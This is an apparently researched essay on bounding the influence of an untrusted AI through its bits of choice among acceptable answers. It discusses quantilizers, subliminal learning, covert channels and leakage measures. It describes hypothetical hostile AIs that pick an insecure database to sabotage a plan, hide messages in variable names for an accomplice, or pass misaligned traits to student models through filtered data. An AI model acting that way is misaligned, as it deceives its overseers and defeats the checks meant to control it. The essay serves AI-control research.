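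A q-quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the baseline does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, by the central inequality with 1/q in place of N. If one in 100,000 bridge designs by human engineers has a hidden fatal flaw, a 0.01-quantilizer based on those designs would produce a design with such a flaw with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The same bound applies to an answerer with log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of choice, but the quantilizer uses that choice for the stated goal.

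Sampling from the top 1% can also work better than taking the single best option when the ranking is imperfect. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyzes systems that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. If errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, generating more answers eventually makes the result worse, because the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one whose score is far too high.

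Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the costs left out of the goal could be unlimited but any benefits left out are limited. If the costs left out have a known limit, either imitating the baseline or choosing the top-ranked action gives a better guarantee. In all three of Carey's simulated tasks, quantilizers did better on the true goal than AIs that maximized a flawed score. They clearly beat imitation in only one, a robot-hopping task with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

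An untrusted answerer can't be left to do the random sampling, because it could pick its favourite answer and present it as random. Fischer's condition takes the random choice away from the answerer. As m approaches N, only about one acceptable answer survives, and the random draw determines which one. Fischer points out that this approximates a quantilizer with a uniform baseline, where q is the fraction of all possible answers that pass the test. For a different baseline, each answer's chance of survival can depend on its probability under that baseline.

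A quantilizer is only as safe as its baseline, and a commenter on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation, called training one an open problem. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten separate choices can make a harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the baseline, whereas one that picks a complete ten-step plan at the start can make it at most ten times as likely.

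## Where the bit count and real influence come apart

Counting acceptable answers gives every choice the same weight, but one choice can matter enormously while thousands of others change nothing. Two answerers with the same number of bits can therefore have very different amounts of influence.

### One bit and the choice of database

In the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, Gwern gave the example of an AI that picks the less secure database for a cancer-curing plan. The database was MongoDB, which by Gwern's account shipped with default passwords that strangers could exploit within hours. The reply pointed out that an AI has more than one bit of choice if it also chooses which decision to control. For example, if it may change at most one of 40 two-way choices, it has 41 possible plans, or 5.4 bits.

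Gwern's broader point still holds, however. Suppose half of all valid plans use the insecure database, and a random condition leaves two plans. A random choice between them is insecure 50% of the time. The AI can submit an insecure plan unless both are secure, so it succeeds 75% of the time. With four plans left, it succeeds 94% of the time. If the two remaining plans use different databases, one bit raises the risk from 50% to 100%, the full doubling that the multiplicative bound allows. Because each bit can double the risk, a small count is reassuring only when the danger is rare to begin with.

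Another commenter suggested that, depending on how chaos theory and quantum randomness work, even one bit of malicious optimization could make doom substantially more likely. Chaos means that a tiny difference between two answers may eventually lead to very different futures. But the AI can still choose between only two futures, so it can at most double the risk of doom compared with choosing at random.

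In Gwern's story, the user asks for the plan dozens of times and finds it reassuring that every version uses MongoDB. If an honest AI would pick each of two databases half the time, 24 MongoDB plans in a row would be a one-in-17-million coincidence and a reason for suspicion. But an honest AI might prefer MongoDB, and the user can't tell whether the repetition is suspicious without knowing what a trusted AI would do.

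### One bit with enormous stakes

Suppose a government asks an AI whether to adopt a policy that will shape the future of the world, and plans to follow its recommendation. No program can check the recommendation, so "yes" and "no" both pass and the AI has only one bit of choice (k = 1). If one of the answers leads to disaster, that one bit is enough for the AI to decide whether the disaster happens.

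The multiplicative bound still holds, because a coin toss would cause the disaster half the time and a hostile AI can only double that risk, to 100%. But without the AI, the government would have relied on its own experts. If they would get the decision wrong 10% of the time, relying on a hostile AI raises the risk tenfold. Measured against the experts' record, the AI has exerted −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, of optimization. The bit count compares the AI with a random choice among acceptable answers, but the government needs to compare the AI with what would have happened without it.

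A useful answer can't be much shorter than "yes" or "no", so the way to limit the AI's influence is to make less depend on its answer. If the experts make the decision and the AI can talk them out of a correct one only 5% of the time, it can raise the risk of a wrong decision from 10% to at most 14.5%.

### Thousands of choices that may change nothing

Suppose an AI writes a program with 1,000 variables and can give each one any of 16 names. That is 4,000 bits of choice, enough for 500 characters of hidden text. But if a compiler discards the names, all 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ versions of the program do the same thing. The count is still an upper bound, but it greatly overstates the AI's influence on what the program does.

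The names in the program can matter if somebody reads them. An accomplice could decode a message hidden in them, and an AI model trained on the program might pick up something that no human reader would notice.

#### When another model learns from the answers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describe an effect called *subliminal learning*. They told one language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output containing anything else, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect also occurred with short Python programs, even though the researchers had told the teacher to avoid comments and unusual variable names.

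In another of their experiments, which is closer to an acceptance test, checking that the answers were correct did not stop a teacher from influencing its students. A teacher with harmful tendencies wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed every solution with a wrong answer or a visible sign of those tendencies. Students trained on the remaining solutions gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

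Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, come closest to testing variable names. They replaced the numbers with words from fixed lists, such as colours, minerals or names. Lists of names strongly transmitted all nine animal preferences tested.

The signal can lie in how often each valid answer is chosen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random sequences kept 40–92% of the effect in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5–36% in a second family, OLMo. An answerer could therefore influence a later model just by using some valid names slightly more often than others, and someone inspecting the names one at a time would see nothing wrong.

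A trusted program can standardize variable names, but ordinary prose is harder to standardize. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases can transmit a preference, so two answers with the same meaning can have different effects on a model trained on them. Anyone who counts them as one answer has to be sure that nobody will train on the original wording.

#### How strong the effect is

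Just reading the answers doesn't seem to be enough to change a model's preferences. Cloud and colleagues found no change when they put the same material in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it.

The training method also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from *LoRA*, which trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all of a model's weights (its internal numbers). They found that medium-sized add-ons transmitted preferences best and that full training didn't transmit them at all. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training and in 13% when given none, compared with its normal rate of 9%.

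In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each size, the smallest add-ons transmitted preferences most strongly. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained named it 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transmitted the preference strongly. The same text, with the same bit count, can therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how someone later trains on it.

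A teacher model can usually pass traits to a student only if the two are closely related. Cloud and colleagues found transmission only between models with the same or closely matched origins, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none in either direction between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student picked up its teacher's skill at counting letters, which raised its accuracy by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

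Tang and colleagues found transmission between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, but it was usually much weaker. Among students that showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, the median rise in the probability of naming the chosen animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model. The median was 0.8 points when the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, although one student in that group gained 61 points.

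One program with 1,000 variable names is unlikely to change a later model much, since most of these experiments used thousands of examples. The risk is greater if a company collects an AI's answers for a year and trains that AI's successor on them. Egan and colleagues offer a partial defence that doesn't require knowing what to look for. They train copies of a model on several kinds of material from the same teacher and look for a change that all the copies share. In tests on one model, removing that change eliminated the animal preference without harming the model's work. But the method always finds some shared change, so people still have to work out whether it is harmful.

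### Dangers that every valid answer shares

Gwern also objected that a plan can be dangerous because of what it omits. An AI asked only for a cure for cancer has no reason to mention that the database needs a new password. If every valid plan leaves this out, they are all dangerous, regardless of which one the AI chooses. Another commenter compared this to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

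An answer can be just as dangerous when k = 0. If a bank's encryption relies on a 600-digit number, anyone who learns its prime factors may be able to impersonate the bank, even though the AI had only one correct answer to give.

Fischer replied that ordinary precautions would prevent such leaks, such as keeping the AI's computer offline in the cancer example and carrying out the plan on a different one. Gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet, and that humanity's incentives and factions themselves amount to a superintelligent adversary.

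A low bit count can limit deliberate sabotage, but it doesn't ensure that people will guard against dangers that valid answers share. The multiplicative bound includes these dangers because they raise the average harm of a random valid answer. To reduce them, people have to change the question or tighten the test, for example by rejecting any plan that keeps a default password, but this works only for dangers they have thought of.

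### Whoever picks the question

Suppose a hospital must choose one of five suppliers and asks an AI which is cheapest. There is one right answer, so k = 0. The same is true if it asks which is fastest or most reliable. But if each supplier comes first on some measure, whoever picks the measure also picks the supplier, and so has log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of choice. The answerer's count omits these bits because it covers only the choice among answers once the question is fixed.

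This is how it should be if the hospital's managers pick the question in the patients' interest. It is a problem if the person who picks it has a stake in one supplier, or if an AI drafts it. If an AI drafts the question, the count has to include the choices it makes in drafting. An AI that can pick any of a million theorems and then determine whether a one-bit filter reports success or failure has 20.9 bits of choice, so the provability oracle accepts only theorems that people chose in advance.

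The person who writes the acceptance test can also influence the choice. Raising the minimum reliability from 95% to 99% might leave only one supplier, which would reduce the AI's bit count to zero. A low count can therefore mean that somebody else has already made the decision.

### Measures that look at consequences

One fix is to count distinct consequences instead of distinct answers. If a program's variable names allow 4,000 bits of choice but never affect what the program does, every choice has the same consequence, so the count is zero bits. This goes further than merging equivalent answers, because answers with different meanings may also have the same consequence. But someone has to predict the consequences, and the count will be too low if the prediction misses an accomplice or a later round of training.

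Another is to measure the gap between the best and worst acceptable answers. If H is the harm an answer does, then

extra harm from the answerer's choice ≤ worst H − average H ≤ worst H − best H

If one of the clinic's eight schedules costs $8,000 in overtime and the other seven cost nothing, the gap between the worst and best schedules is $8,000 and the average cost is $1,000. The answerer can therefore raise the expected cost by at most $7,000 above that average. Unlike the bit count, the gap reflects the stakes, but calculating it requires knowing the worst answer, which a random sample will usually miss. The gap is also zero when every answer is equally disastrous, so people should report the worst harm along with it.

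| Case | Bits of selection | Distinct results | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans with different databases | 1 | 2 | A leaked AI model |
| "Yes" or "no" on a world-changing policy | 1 | 2 | A global disaster |
| 1,000 variable names that a compiler discards | 4,000 | 1 | None |
| Eight plans, all with the same fatal flaw | 3 | 1 | None, though every plan is harmful |
| One right answer to somebody else's loaded question | 0 | 1 | None |

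#### Information about a particular secret

If the main worry is a leak, people can name the secret and limit how much the answers reveal about it. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) gives the example of an attacker who wants to know only whether a set of data includes Alice's. An answer can reveal at most one bit about that yes-or-no fact, even if the answerer has 4,000 bits of choice. But the same answer could reveal thousands of bits about a secret that nobody thought to name. The measure also doesn't cover harm that involves no secret, such as putting Dora on duty on Wednesday.

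#### Weighting a leak by what it is worth

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g-leakage*, which measures how much a leak helps an attacker. A *gain function*, g(w, x), gives the attacker's benefit from taking action w when the secret is x. It can reward an attacker for coming close, for guessing only part of the secret, or for being right within several tries. As *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) points out, it can also make some secrets more valuable than others. Before seeing the answer, the attacker can expect at best

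V = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

where p(x) is the probability of each secret. The leakage compares this with what the attacker can expect after seeing the answer.

For example, suppose a safe has 1,024 equally likely codes. A thief who enters the right one gets $1 million, and a thief who enters a wrong one pays a $10,000 fine. A blind guess loses about $9,000 on average, so the thief does better not to guess. An answer that reveals three bits of the code leaves 128 possibilities, and a guess still loses about $2,100 on average, so those three bits alone are worth nothing to the thief. A fourth bit leaves 64 possibilities and makes the theft worthwhile, because a guess now gains about $5,800 on average.

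When no gain is negative, an answer with N possible values can multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most N, for the same reason that choosing among N answers can multiply expected harm by at most N. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) develops a family of measures based on how much the attacker's expected gain is multiplied. The limit doesn't apply to the safe, where the thief's expected profit rises from zero to $5,800, because the fine is a negative gain.

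G-leakage comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it requires someone to write a gain function. An untrusted AI's aims are unknown, so people would have to guess them or consider many possible gain functions. The plain bit count is cruder but doesn't require knowing what the AI wants.

### The small message criterion

Computer security researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s about *covert channels*, which are ways of sending information through a computer system that its designers never intended. They usually judged a channel by its *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can reliably send information over a long period.

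Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that a channel with zero capacity can still be dangerous. In their example, the first bit takes one tick of a clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

which falls towards zero as n grows. Yet the channel delivers four bits perfectly in 15 ticks. Another of their channels sends 100 bits in the first tick and nothing but noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero.

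They proposed adding a *small message criterion*, which sets tolerable limits on a covert message's length, speed of arrival and accuracy. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive information. A later work, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, draws a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed amount of leaked information would compromise and those that only a sufficiently fast leak would compromise.

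A total bit count avoids the problem with averages because it adds up everything an untrusted AI can send in a session. But people still need to know how short a damaging message could be. Even the clinic's three bits a week could deliver a 128-bit encryption key in 43 weeks.

Making a message less accurate can also make a system much slower for honest users. In one of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, a database accepts an update only if all 15 users agree, and a spy among them sends a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. If the other users sometimes refuse at random, the spy's zeros become unreliable, but honest updates also fail more often. By Moskowitz and Kang's formula, an update takes about five attempts on average if every user refuses 10% of the time, and about 210 if every user refuses 30% of the time.

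### Why utilities don't convert neatly into bits

A bit count of an AI's choice leaves out how much is at stake, so a single number that combines the two might seem better. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power also leaves out the stakes, because it depends only on how an AI ranks the possible outcomes. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. A solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's solution and only slightly better. One commenter gave the example of a problem where half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit of optimization is enough to reach that score, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

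The natural fix is to use a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the AI values it, but these numbers have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying them all by ten, or adding 50 to each, would change none of the AI's choices, even between gambles. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore argues that a measure is very questionable if such changes affect it.

One method it reviews, from John Wentworth, has this problem. It turns utilities into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is its utility. The expected number of bits needed to describe an outcome in a code based on these probabilities is then

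constant − expected utility

so each extra unit of expected utility saves exactly one bit. If utility is money in dollars, a plan that earns $3 more than another scores three bits more. In cents, the same plan scores 300 bits more.

Another attempt measures every utility from the worst possible outcome. It takes the default expected utility above this minimum and finds what share comes from outcomes at least as good as the one the AI reached. The share stays the same if the utilities are rescaled or shifted, but it depends heavily on the worst outcome. For example, if four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the AI reaches the best one, the share is 5/8, or 0.68 bits. Adding an outcome that has a utility of −1,000 but can never happen changes the share to 1,005/4,008, or almost exactly two bits, even though the AI and its real options are the same.

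The gap between the best and worst acceptable answers also depends on the worst case, which is appropriate here because the answerer could submit the worst acceptable answer. The gap is measured in dollars or lives, so changing the unit doesn't mislead anyone. Reporting the number of bits and the amount of harm separately is clearer than combining them into one score.

### How to report a bit count

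An honest report should include:

- **The question and the test.** Who chose them, when, and what alternatives did they consider? Did an AI help?
- **What the count covers.** Does it count whole answers, merged answers or only the parts that matter? If some answers count as one, which trusted program makes them identical?
- **How people got the number.** Is it exact, an estimate with a stated chance of error, or a proved upper bound?
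- **The whole session.** Does the total include repeated questions, refusals and timing?
- **Who can see the answers.** Could an accomplice read them, or could somebody use them to train another model?
- **The risk without the answerer's influence.** How harmful is a random acceptable answer, and what would people have done without the AI?
- **The worst case.** How harmful is the worst acceptable answer, and do all the acceptable answers share a danger?
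- **The shortest damaging message.** How many bits would an accomplice need, and how soon could they arrive?

The clinic's report might read: "The manager fixed the rules in January without help from an AI. A program checks each schedule and rejects any extra text. We tried all 24 arrangements, and eight pass. The AI can also refuse, so it has 3.17 bits of choice a week, or 165 bits a year. Replies always appear at noon on Friday. Visitors can see the schedule on the wall, and nobody will use it to train a model. Random valid schedules cost $1,000 in overtime on average, and the worst costs $8,000. The manager's own schedules cost about $500. The AI could send an accomplice a 128-bit key within a year, so we keep it away from our passwords."
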